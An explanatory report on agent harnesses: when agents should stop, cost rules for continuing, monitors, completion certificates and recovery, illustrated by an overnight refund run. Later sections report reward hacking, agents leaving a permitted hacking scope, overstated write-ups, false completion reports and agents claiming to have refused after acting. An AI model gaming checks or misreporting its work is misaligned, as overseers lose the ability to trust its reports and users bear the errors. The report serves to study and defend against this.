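| No progress | Twenty lookups in a row bring no new receipt | The harness or a separate monitor | The last real progress, the calls since then |
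| Goal impossible | A customer's account no longer exists | The agent; a tool or a person should confirm it | Each route tried and what ruled it out |
| Evidence missing | Nobody can say whether refund 17 went through | The harness, from an intention without a result, or the agent | The open question, where the agent looked and when |
| Permission missing | A refund exceeds the overnight limit | The gate that checks actions | The proposed action, the rule that blocked it, who could approve it |
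| A person's order | The manager cancels the run | The harness | Who gave the order, when, which requests had already gone out |

A log entry that reads only "stopped" is not much use, because different reasons for stopping call for different responses. A bigger budget helps if the run ran out of tool calls, but wastes money if the goal is impossible. Some reasons also affect only part of the task. A manager's order to stop ends the whole run, but an agent that only lacks evidence about customer 17 should still continue with customers 18 to 40.

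Ordinary code can detect a spent budget, a missing permission or a person's order. The other three often take judgement, and agents are not reliable at it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version and refuse or ask about the other, which differed in a single detail. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models did best when they lacked a suitable tool (67%) and worst when the evidence conflicted (28%). In some tasks, the reason to stop emerged only during the run. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent saw the reason in a tool result and carried on.

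Agents also sometimes gave poor accounts of what they had done. In 17.8% of the runs where they should have refused, they held back but never said why. In 2.6% they acted and then claimed to have refused. The harness should therefore attach its own list of completed actions to any explanation the agent gives.

A harness can rely less on the model's judgement by setting requirements in advance. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services, proposes a contract for each level of autonomy. Each contract lists the tools the agent may use, the evidence an action needs, the independent checks it must pass, the budget and the records to keep. Code can then detect missing permissions and, often, missing evidence.

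### The value of one more block of work

Suppose finishing a task is worth $20, and the next block of work costs $2 and has a 5% chance of finishing it. The expected gain is 0.05 × $20 = $1, which is less than the cost, so the agent should stop, regardless of how much it has already spent.

Stopping can also have a value, and continuing can carry a risk. Let *V* be the value of finishing, *S* the value of stopping now, *p* the chance that the block finishes the task, *c* its cost and *r* the expected harm from it. If the agent will stop should the block fail, it should continue only when

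*p*(*V* − *S*) > *c* + *r*.

If a person could finish the task for $8, stopping is worth $12, and the 5% chance adds only 0.05 × $8 = $0.40. If the block also has a 1% chance of causing a duplicate payment that costs the shop $50, *r* is another 0.01 × $50 = $0.50.

This rule can stop an agent too early, because a block that doesn't finish the task may still make later blocks more promising. The value of continuing at block *k* is

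*W*ₖ = *p*ₖ*V* − *c*ₖ − *r*ₖ + (1 − *p*ₖ) × max(*S*, *W*ₖ₊₁),

and the agent should continue while *W*ₖ is greater than *S*. In the $20 example, with *S* and *r* at zero, suppose the first block probably won't fix a bug but will reveal its cause, which gives a second $2 block a 50% chance of success. The two blocks together are worth −$1 + 0.95 × ($10 − $2) = $6.60, so the agent should continue. The second block needs a chance of only about 15% to justify the first.

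But if every later block also has a 5% chance, looking ahead doesn't help. The agent would need 20 blocks on average and spend $40 to earn $20. The decision therefore depends on how accurate the estimates of later success are, and an over-optimistic agent can always justify one more block.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates with five models in four environments: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the search task Search-R1, software repair on SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse business. They recorded each run without a budget limit, then replayed it turn by turn. At every turn before the last, they asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model had to give a range or answer "impossible".

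In all four environments, all five models underestimated the remaining need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Task performance correlated only weakly with forecasting accuracy, at about 0.35.

Even so, the late warnings were useful. Stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The results varied greatly between environments, as these figures for the five models show.

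| Environment | Tokens saved in failed runs | False "impossible" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 2 of 1,677 |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 15 of 2,843 |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0 of 2,560 |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 545 of 6,399 |

The warehouse accounts for 97% of the false alarms and the largest savings. It has no natural point of success, so Lin and colleagues set a cash target and resource limits for each run, and made half of the targets unreachable. The SWE-bench row is probably a better guide for coding agents. The totals in the last column seem to include forecasts from failed runs, so a successful run's risk of a false alarm is higher than the table suggests. The savings don't account for the tokens that the forecasts would use.

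Training can improve a model's judgment of whether a task is feasible. A small Qwen model judged feasibility correctly in 25.5% of Sokoban positions before training and in about 90% after learning from labelled examples. But training on one task transferred poorly to another, so a developer would probably need examples from the kind of work the agent does.

### Recognising a dead end without leaving it

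Even an agent that correctly judges what it has just seen may not act on that judgement. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had seven agents answer questions by searching a small set of documents, with at most eight actions per question. In some runs, they replaced search results with irrelevant paragraphs for all or part of the run. They asked a copy of the agent whether each result was useful, so that the question could not influence the run.

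The researchers recorded some agents' judgements of the source's results. When the source failed throughout, those agents called its results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one unprompted. When the harness made it answer, it got 114 right from memory.

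The researchers then tried several remedies. They stated the budget in the prompt, stated a rule to answer after five useless results in a row, or put a price on each search. They also had the harness enforce the rule by removing every option except answering. The table gives the average success rate across six failure patterns, from no failures to permanent failure.

| Model | No remedy | Stated budget | Stated rule | Enforced rule | Stated budget and enforced rule |
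|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 20.6% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 26.7% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 43.9% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 52.6% | 57.2% | 57.8% |

Stating the rule had little effect. Stating the budget raised success about as much as enforcing the rule did, and more for Qwen2.5-7B, but the smaller models still didn't respond to the evidence and mostly answered on their last permitted action. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget to 16 actions, these models waited until the sixteenth to answer and made about twice as many calls to a failing source, but didn't succeed more often. The enforced rule stopped them at the same point under either budget.

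Zhang and colleagues compared agents at the same step to separate the effect of evidence from that of elapsed time. An agent that follows the evidence should stop more often when all its results so far have been useless than when at least one has been useful. None of the four models in the table did so without a remedy. Claude Sonnet 5 partly did, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it. The smaller models still tended to wait for the deadline when each search carried a penalty of 0.05, against 1 for a correct answer.

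The limit of five suits this experiment because every source that recovered did so after at most three failures. If sources recovered more slowly, the agent could stop just before a source recovered. The right way to stop also depends on the task. A wrong answer to a quiz question does little harm, but an agent that has made five useless lookups of refund 17 should not guess whether the customer has the money. The harness should then allow the agent only to hand the case to a person.

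### How sessions end when nobody sets a limit

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, studied stopping in much longer runs. They asked coding agents to write programs that play games, including StarCraft II and Civilization. The agents could test their programs any number of times, and nobody told them of a budget or a deadline. Huang and Xiao later scored successive versions of the programs on hidden test games.

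Agents that had seen their program succeed usually polished it for a while and stopped. In most sessions of the main game, a dungeon game, the agent never saw its program succeed. Those sessions tended to end after an amount of new input that depended on the model, from about 102,000 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. For most models, the typical amount hardly changed between games, although individual sessions varied two- or threefold.

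GPT-6 Astra behaved differently. It had already seen evidence of success in all 14 of the sessions it ended itself, and it never stopped straight after a failed test. But Astra solved these games quickly, so we can't tell from these sessions how long it would persist with a task it could not solve. The explanation for the other models is also tentative, since Huang and Xiao fitted it after seeing the data. Each model ran in its own developer's harness, which may account for some of the differences between models.

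Many sessions went on long after progress had slowed. In the dungeon game, the strongest models reached nine tenths of their final score within the first 25–40% of a session. Huang and Xiao mention Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976), which says that a foraging animal should leave a patch when its rate of return there falls to the average it could get elsewhere. By that standard, an agent with other tasks waiting should often have moved on sooner. However, at the hardest StarCraft II levels that a model could still win, long sessions kept bringing improvements. A long session did not guarantee a good result. One GPT-5.6 Sol session on Civilization ran for about 190 hours and produced a program that lost all 16 test games, while programs from two other sessions with the same model and settings won 12 and 16.

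Most sessions stopped before their context was large enough to trigger compaction, so a full context window doesn't explain most of these endings. An exception is the early wrap-up, sometimes called "context anxiety", that Anthropic saw in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not in Claude Opus 4.5. Because such behavior varies between models, developers should retest stopping rules whenever the model changes. One simple test is to give an agent that stopped early a fresh context and its notes, and see whether it finds more to do.

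### Hard limits and learned signals

A hard limit, such as a maximum number of turns, needs no judgement about the task, but it has to cover the loop that might not stop. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 projects. Common frameworks offer limits, but developers may leave them out, turn them off or put them around the wrong part of the program. In one project, the code kept calling the model as long as each reply contained a web search request, with no limit on the number of searches or the time, and each search made the conversation longer. The scan can only find loops that are visible in the source code, so the true number could be higher.

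A hard limit can also end a run just before it succeeds. A learned signal is meant to avoid this by stopping only runs that look likely to fail. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the records of finished coding runs to predict failure from an agent's three most recent steps. The monitor scores the run at step 5 and every third step after that, and ends it if the failure score crosses a threshold.

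Liang and colleagues also worked out when such a monitor pays for itself. Suppose it avoids a share *g* of the running cost, adds a share *m* for its own checks, and stops a share *r* of the runs that would have succeeded. The cost per success is then multiplied by

(1 − *g* + *m*)/(1 − *r*),

so it falls only if *g* > *m* + *r*. The table compares StopLoss with large models doing the same job.

| Agent and tasks | Monitor | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped | Change in cost per success |
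|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | StopLoss | 1.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.2% | 20.2% | +116.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-bench Pro | StopLoss | 27.8% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.2% | 29.0% | +59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench Pro | StopLoss | 8.4% | 19.8% | −30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 5 | 4.7% | 31.1% | −26.5% |

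On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 spent on the runs it monitored. A large model was a reasonable choice for monitoring when the runs were expensive, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. There, Claude Opus 5 saved nearly as much as StopLoss while stopping fewer good runs and more bad ones.

The false stops are more worrying. With GPT-5.6 Luna, StopLoss used the same threshold on both sets of tasks, chosen to stop at most 5% of successful runs in the calibration data. It stopped 1.0% of successful runs on one set and 27.8% on the other, SWE-bench Pro. Successful runs on SWE-bench Pro were longer, which may have given the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. A developer therefore can't assume that a threshold will limit false stops as intended on new tasks.

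Cost per success is also a poor guide when a success is worth much more than the computing. In the first row of the table, StopLoss saved about $1.50 over 425 runs and lost three successes. That is a good trade only if a success is worth less than about 50 cents. If each success were worth $20, the three lost successes would be worth $60, about twice the cost of running all 425 tasks to the end.

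*AgentStop* (2026) monitors runs for low confidence in the model's output, long replies and repeated steps. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses the model's internal activity instead, so its method works only for those with access to the model's internals. In its best result, on the TextCraft task, it cut generated tokens by 60.2% with a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, and by 45.0% with a target of 95%.

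A simple step limit can save more than half as many tokens as a trained monitor. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the same coding runs, with each method set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. The paper's own monitor saved 20.4% of all tokens, an adapted version of AgentStop saved 12.5%, and a step limit alone saved 11.4%. A well-chosen step limit may therefore be enough for a developer who has no records to train a monitor on.

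False stops do less harm if the harness can try again. Wang, Lyu and colleagues also set their monitor to stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, then restarted every stopped task with a fresh context. With restarts from scratch, the agent solved 66.8% of tasks, compared with 66.6% without the monitor. When the new attempt could also inspect the old attempt's code changes and choose whether to use them, the share rose to 71.8%. Restarting this way is safe for code in a sandbox, but a restarted refund run would also need the event log.

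### Limits on repeated recovery

Restarts need their own limits, or a harness could keep recovering the same broken run forever. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* says that its agent software, by default, stops trying to recover an interrupted turn after ten attempts or five minutes without progress. Both counts reset whenever the agent makes progress. A developer can also cap the total work done since the interruption, or supply a function that stops recovery when spending gets too high. When recovery stops, the software shows the user a message and passes the reason to the developer's code.

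Resetting the counts protects a long run that is recovering well. But the cap on total work is off by default, so a run that keeps producing output could continue indefinitely. In the refund run, another lookup of refund 17 produces output but should not count as progress. Only a receipt or a definite answer from the payment service should reset the count. The harness should also keep the count outside the checkpoint, as Zhang and Liu's system does.

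Cloudflare's software also marks an interrupted tool call as an error so the model doesn't silently run it again. For refund 17, an error could suggest the payment failed. The developer can change the wording to "outcome unknown", which would be more accurate.

A sensible rule for refund 17 might be to look it up after one minute, ten minutes and an hour, then hand it to a person while the agent continues with the other customers. The harness should also stop starting new refunds slightly before the budget runs out. If it reserves ten tool calls, the agent can finish the current customer's email and write the hand-over note, and the hard limit won't fall between a refund and its confirmation.

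## How to check that a finished task is finished

If the refund run hits neither a limit nor a dead end, the agent will eventually report that all 40 customers have received their refunds. The harness must then accept or reject that report. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveys how 17 widely used agent frameworks make this decision.

| What ends a normal run | Frameworks |
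|---|---|
| The model replies without calling a tool | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangChain, LangGraph's ready-made agent, Vercel AI SDK, Agno |
| The model calls a special "finished" tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT |
| The model writes an agreed phrase | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| The model decides, in a way the documentation doesn't specify | MetaGPT, Mastra |
| The program's own state or a counter | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify, Semantic Kernel |
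| Not documented | CrewAI |

In 13 of the 17 frameworks surveyed, a run ends when the model signals that it should. The survey chose frameworks for variety, so this isn't an estimate for all agent software. A counter can end a run without relying on the model, but it doesn't check the work. Semantic Kernel, for example, stops a run after five rounds by default, whether or not the task is done.

A reply without a tool call is an especially ambiguous sign that a task is finished, because the model may have stopped to ask a question or explain a problem. OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, records any such reply as "finished", which it defines as having completed the task, even though it has a separate status for runs that are stuck. Pipecat, a framework for voice agents, doesn't query the model again after a tool returns an empty result. In a harness like that, a lookup of refund 17 that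 found nothing would end the agent's turn just when it needed to act.

Calling a "finished" tool is more deliberate, but the model can still be wrong. In one task from τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the agent had to raise a phone's data speed to at least 200 megabits per second. It called the tool when the speed was only 27.5, which ended the run. In this mode of the benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 30, although some of those zeros may have causes other than calling the tool too early.

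### Progress reports at different stages

Wang, Wang and Wu tested whether models can track a task's progress. They told agents on τ²-bench's telecom tasks to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. To find the correct label, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state. This could not distinguish "still gathering information" from "ready to act", so they accepted either label until the agent made its first change.

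Eleven models ran the full set of tasks, and four of them nearly always left out the label. The table shows how often the other seven reported the right stage.

| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 12% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, formatting set aside | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra, formatting set aside | 100% | 100% | 48% |
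| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 16% | 84% |
| Grok 4.6 | 96% | 54% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 74% | 64% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 0% at every stage under the original scoring rules because it wrapped each reply in a data format that the scoring program couldn't read. With the wrapper removed, it was right 100% of the time mid-task but only 48.1% after completion. A harness with an equally strict parser would have received no usable reports from it, even though it was the most accurate model mid-task.

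Errors in judging a task's stage can make an agent stop too early or too late. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong labels were for a stage the task had already passed, and the rest were premature reports of completion. Astra's wrong labels after completion were all for an earlier stage. It never reported completion at the 18 points that followed a transfer to a human, or at 42 others where the customer hadn't yet said the problem was solved. Its 65 correct reports all came from the remaining 75 points. Astra may have been waiting for confirmation, but the experiment didn't test this. Waiting is reasonable when a customer can say whether the phone works, but an agent handling a refund overnight has no customer there to confirm it.

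A correct result doesn't show that the reports along the way were correct. In one run, GPT-5.5 mislabelled the stage at both mid-task points but still solved the customer's problem.

### Scripted checkpoints

When a report is due in a τ²-bench conversation depends on what the agent and the customer do, so Wang, Wang and Wu built a second test, StageIF, with 12 scripted tasks. One task is to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The script stops after the meeting has been moved, and the model should report that the task is partly done. It can fail by leaving out the report, sending the notifications without reporting first, using the wrong format, or naming the wrong stage.

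Six of the seven models in the main comparison reported less reliably before completion than at completion, by 29 to 89 percentage points. The seventh, GPT-5.5, showed no clear difference. Most of the failures were missing reports or premature tool calls, but on τ²-bench the models with the largest mid-task drop failed mostly by naming the wrong stage. Telling the model the correct stage barely helped, so not knowing the stage can't be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 5, which the researchers added later, was right 98.8% of the time at completion in StageIF but only 63.6% on τ²-bench, so developers can't assume that a model's accuracy on one kind of task will carry over to another.

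Across nine models, the share of false "completed" reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers removed the tool for the remaining step and stated that another system would handle it. The models may have meant that they had nothing left to do themselves. Similarly, if the shop disabled the refund tool at customer 31 and passed the last ten customers to its finance team, the agent might report "completed" because it had finished its own share of the work, even though the task was unfinished.

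Asking the model again is a poor way to check whether it finished a task. Researchers asked six models directly about a stage they had wrongly reported as complete, and all 820 answers were again "completed".

### Reading the state instead of the report

Wang, Wang and Wu also compared ways of ending a run, using eight models and 576 runs for each. One harness read the model's stage labels and ended the run if a label was missing. Another handed the turn back to the user when the model made no tool call. A third checked the actual state of the task and prompted the agent to continue if work remained.

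| How the harness decided | Tasks completed | Main reasons for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stage labels | 40.8% | Stalled (33.3%), missing label (22.7%) |
| No tool call | 53.8% | Stalled (45.5%) |
| Actual state of the task | 81.1% | Stalled (18.6%) |

With stage labels, a false claim of completion ended only 1.6% of runs, so missing labels were the larger problem. Checking the actual state keeps the harness from accepting unfinished work, but the agent still needs a way to finish it, so the advantage of this check depended on the harness's next message. The agent completed 81.1% of tasks when that message let it use default values for missing details, as the user's messages did under the other two rules. Without that permission, it completed only 40.8%.

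### Making the agent show its evidence

A harness can read the state directly only if somebody has written a check for that task. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes a more general method called Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT). The agent can't end a run as complete by declaring it complete. It has to submit a certificate, and an ordinary program compares the certificate with two other records:

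- The contract, *R*, lists the claims that a finished task must support. For each claim it specifies which people, items and dates the evidence must cover, how many receipts are needed and which calculations are allowed. The agent doesn't write the contract.
- The ledger, *E*, holds a receipt for each tool call, with the call's arguments, its response, whether it succeeded and what it covered.
- The certificate, *C*, contains the agent's claims. Each claim consists of a required item, a value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that produces the value from them.

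The program computes *V*(*C*, *E*, *R*), which is either "complete" or "continue", in five steps:

1. It checks that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, by comparing digests (short fingerprints that change if the underlying record changes).
2. It checks that every required claim is present, and that there are no forbidden extras or conflicting records.
3. It looks up each cited receipt and checks that the call succeeded and its result was valid.
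4. It checks the scope of the receipts, meaning that they concern the right person or item and the right dates, and that their number is correct.
5. It repeats each calculation from the receipts and compares the result with the claimed value.

If any step fails or the program encounters an internal error, it returns "continue" and the reasons. The calculations come from a fixed list that includes sums, differences, rankings and comparisons between periods, so the agent can't supply its own code.

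For the refund run, the shop could require a claim for each of the 40 refund requests, supported by one payment receipt with the right request number and amount. It could also require the total refunded and one email receipt per customer. Suppose the payment service has never confirmed refund 17, but the agent tries to report all 40 refunds as complete, with a total of £1,612.00.

| What the agent puts in the certificate | Why the program rejects it |
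|---|---|
| It leaves out customer 17 | A required claim is missing |
| It cites the request that timed out | The call has no successful result |
| It cites the receipt for customer 16 | The receipt covers a different refund |
| It makes up a receipt number | The ledger has no such receipt |
| It cites 39 receipts for the total | They add up to £1,573.50 |

The agent then has to look up refund 17. If the payment service confirms the payment, the lookup supplies the missing receipt. If nobody can confirm it, the program will return "continue" indefinitely, because it has no test for a task that can't be finished. So the harness needs a separate rule for handing unfinished work to a person.

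### How well certificates worked

Liu first tested ECT on recorded situations. Each of 48 invented tasks, such as adding up figures or comparing two periods, had one sound version and eight versions with a planted fault. The faults included a missing claim, a receipt for the wrong item and a tool error hidden inside an apparently successful reply. The main results come from 36 tasks that Liu did not use during development.

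| Method | Faulty cases accepted as complete (of 288) | Sound cases not accepted (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the agent's completion signal | 252 | 0 |
| Existing completion critic (main comparison) | 252 | 0 |
| A language model reads the full record | 56 | 18 |
| A check that knows the correct answer | 144 | 0 |
| ECT | 0 | 0 |

The existing critic was no better than taking the agent's word. It used built-in shortcuts in all of these cases, and for seven of the eight faults it accepted every case. A language model that read the full record caught most of the faults but did not accept half of the sound cases. The check that had the correct answer accepted half of the faulty cases, presumably because an answer can be right when its evidence is wrong.

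Liu designed the faults around requirements that the program checks, which makes ECT's zero less impressive. When Liu switched off the check for missing claims, ECT accepted all 36 cases with that fault. With the recalculation switched off, it likewise accepted every case with altered values. The experiment shows that these checks work, but not that they catch every kind of wrong completion.

A second experiment let the agent continue after a rejection. Liu started runs on new tasks from two points, one with sufficient evidence and one with incomplete evidence that the agent could still repair. The critic now ran inside its full controller, which could try once to rescue a stuck run. The main analysis covers 22 tasks, with three runs from each starting point under each method.

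| Method | Ended too early, from an incomplete start (of 66) | Supported completions, from both starts (of 132) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic with its controller | 40 | 92 | 1.09 |
| A language model reads the full record | 18 | 64 | 2.34 |
| ECT | 0 | 97 | 1.99 |

ECT prevented every premature ending without reducing the number of supported completions. The agent reached 97 with ECT and 92 with the controller, a difference too small to show that ECT increases them. Under both, it completed all 66 runs that began with sufficient evidence. Among the runs that began with incomplete evidence, it completed 31 with ECT and 26 with the controller. The remaining 35 runs with ECT did not reach completion, so ECT mostly turned false completions into unfinished runs. That is an improvement if someone picks up the unfinished work.

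ECT used about 4,650 more tokens per run than the controller, took 2.3 seconds longer and cost a quarter of a cent more. This difference is negligible beside a wrongly reported batch of refunds, although it would probably be larger for a longer task with more claims. The tasks were short and artificial, the tools were simulated, and each run allowed only four decisions and three extra tool calls. On three kinds of fault that were not in the first experiment, ECT again ended no run too early, while the controller ended 6 of 18 too early. That is encouraging, but 18 runs are too few to rule out occasional failures.

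### What a certificate can miss

A certificate proves only that the ledger supports the claims in the contract. Liu states explicitly that the program relies on a contract that covers everything that matters and a ledger that is accurate. Digests reveal changes to a record, but not a false record that was consistent from the start.

The proposed refund contract has this kind of gap. It requires one payment receipt per refund request. If the agent has paid customer 17 twice, the ledger holds two receipts for that customer, and the agent can cite either one. Every claim is true and the 40 cited receipts add up to the correct total, so the program accepts the run as complete even though the shop has overpaid by £38.50.

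The shop could close the gap by requiring a claim about all the refunds issued overnight, supported by a fresh list from the payment service. A list of 41 payments would then contradict the required count of 40. Like any lookup, the list can miss a payment that is still being processed, so the shop would still need idempotency keys.

The contract must also cover how the agent reached the result. Receipts with timestamps can show whether each confirmation email followed its refund. The harness can check the log of tool calls for forbidden actions, provided the log includes every action. A fixed list of calculations is much less useful for tasks such as writing a clear report or designing a sound experiment, because no receipt can establish that the work is good.

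### When an agent passes the check but not the task

Gaps in a check do more damage if agents exploit them. Passing a check without doing the work it is meant to verify is called reward hacking, because models can learn to do this from training that rewards them for passing. The security company Gray Swan measures it in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one model's results on Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, an agent can finish each task either honestly or by breaking a stated rule, for instance by shipping insecure code.

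Cheating rates vary widely between models, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Over 40 independent situations of this kind, even an agent with a rate of 0.8% has a 27% chance of cheating at least once, and one with a rate of 4.1% has an 81% chance. These scenarios are built to offer a shortcut, so the rate per ordinary task is probably lower. But Gray Swan argues, in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that agents encounter such shortcuts many times a day.

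The rates also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate of any model tested, and the next lowest was 39%. Developers can use such tests to compare models, but not to predict how many completion reports will be false.

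Agents may be more likely to cheat when they have no honest way to finish. When the model Beam could solve a hacking exercise within the permitted scope, it stayed there in all five attempts, but when the only solution lay outside, it left the scope in four of five. The samples are tiny, but the pattern is a reason to let an agent end a run with a truthful "39 done, one unresolved", because a harness that accepts only "complete" gives the agent a reason to make the last refund look finished.

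Stressing valid results in the prompt reduces reward hacking only a little. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as test data that overlaps with the training data, so that an agent can get a high score without building a good model. Across all tasks and models, 57.1% of the judges' verdicts classed the submitted solution as reward hacking. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by about six percentage points.

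Agents' written reports can be just as misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, yet the agents' write-ups overstated their results. A reader needed the measured comparison with the human method to know how large the shortfall was.

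An agent may also declare its work finished after its own checks have found serious problems. In another study, agents had six days and a $3,000 budget for model use to answer research questions from unpublished papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, written by members of the research team, reports that the agents' self-reviews raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that both runs ended with more than half of the budget unspent and that one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. The original papers' authors rejected both results. The study covered only two research questions, so it can't show how common this is, but it does show that a self-review is of little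 use if the agent can finish without resolving the problems it found.

A tester can check whether an agent reports honestly by giving it a task that includes something it can't honestly complete. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses programming problems in which one of the visible tests expects a wrong answer. The instructions forbid special treatment of the tests and tell the agent to stop and explain if it can't complete the task. An honest agent therefore fails a test or stops, and a perfect score is evidence of cheating. The shop could do the same in a test run by adding a 41st refund to an account that doesn't exist. The correct report is 40 refunds paid and one impossible, so the tester would know at once that a report of 41 paid is false.

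## What failed runs and user reports show

In a fault-injection test, the tester knows what went wrong and when, but if recovery fails in ordinary use, the only record is often a complaint from the user who lost work. In November 2026, Hapuarachchi surveyed the public evidence on 50 systems: 26 coding harnesses, 12 runtimes for persistent agents, and 12 research systems.

The survey covered eight recovery mechanisms: resuming from a checkpoint, retries and timeouts, undoing the agent's own changes, compensation, validation checks, human approval, sandboxing and logs. A search for each system and mechanism found 128 reports by identifiable people who had used the mechanism in a real run. None of the reports was about a research system. The run recovered fully in 19 cases and partly in 54. Recovery failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10.

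| Mechanism | Reports | Full recoveries | Typical reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 | The session resumed only after the user cleared old locks by hand, or came back without its settings |
| Undo or rollback | 15 | 1 | The undo also discarded the user's own work |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 | A person stopped a runaway loop, or approved an action that destroyed files |
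| Logs | 25 | 7 | A saved transcript let a person diagnose and repair the run |

The other 39 reports cover retries, sandboxing and validation checks, and only three of them describe a full recovery. No report describes compensation.

Undo removed too much in one of the cases and too little in another. A user of the coding agent Aider ran the undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. A user of another agent, Kilo Code, reverted a session and found that the main agent's edits were gone but its sub-agents' edits remained. A harness that recorded who made each change could probably avoid both mistakes.

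Of the 27 reports about checkpoints, 13 describe an outright failure. None of the 25 about logs does, partly because a log has fewer ways to fail. It can't restore the wrong thing because it doesn't restore anything, and the person who reads it has to make the repair.

### Why these counts are not failure rates

The 1-in-27 figure does not measure how often resuming from a checkpoint works. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is GitHub issues, public bug reports that people file when something breaks. If a harness resumed 999 sessions correctly and lost one, the lost session might well be the only one with a public record.

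The survey excluded general statements of habit, so it would not count a user's report of resuming sessions every day without trouble. It also recorded at most one result for each combination of system and mechanism. The 27 checkpoint reports therefore come from 27 different systems, and a harness with hundreds of complaints counts the same as a harness with one.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each graded all 50 systems without seeing the other's answers, and they gave the same grade in 298 of 400 cases. In 35 cases they agreed that someone had used a mechanism in a real run but disagreed about how it turned out, so the split between full, partial and failed recovery is less certain than the total. AI agents settled the disagreements. Hapuarachchi then checked every final grade and outcome against the sources, but no second person did so independently.

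The survey is good evidence that people rely on these mechanisms, since 36 of the 38 harnesses and runtimes had at least one report of real use. Developers can also use it as a list of things to test, such as whether undo preserves the user's edits and whether a resumed session keeps its permissions.

### Errors that a restore would bring back

A checkpoint can also work perfectly but not help, because the saved plan is wrong. Wang and colleagues looked for such cases in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer research questions, and seven came from a second collection of mixed tasks. An AI annotator read each run in full and identified the earliest error that contributed to the final failure.

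In the Who&When runs, that error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through. If a harness had saved a checkpoint after every tenth of such a run, only the first checkpoint would have predated the error. The most common errors were bad decisions made with adequate information (42% of all 95 runs) and invented facts or results (26%).

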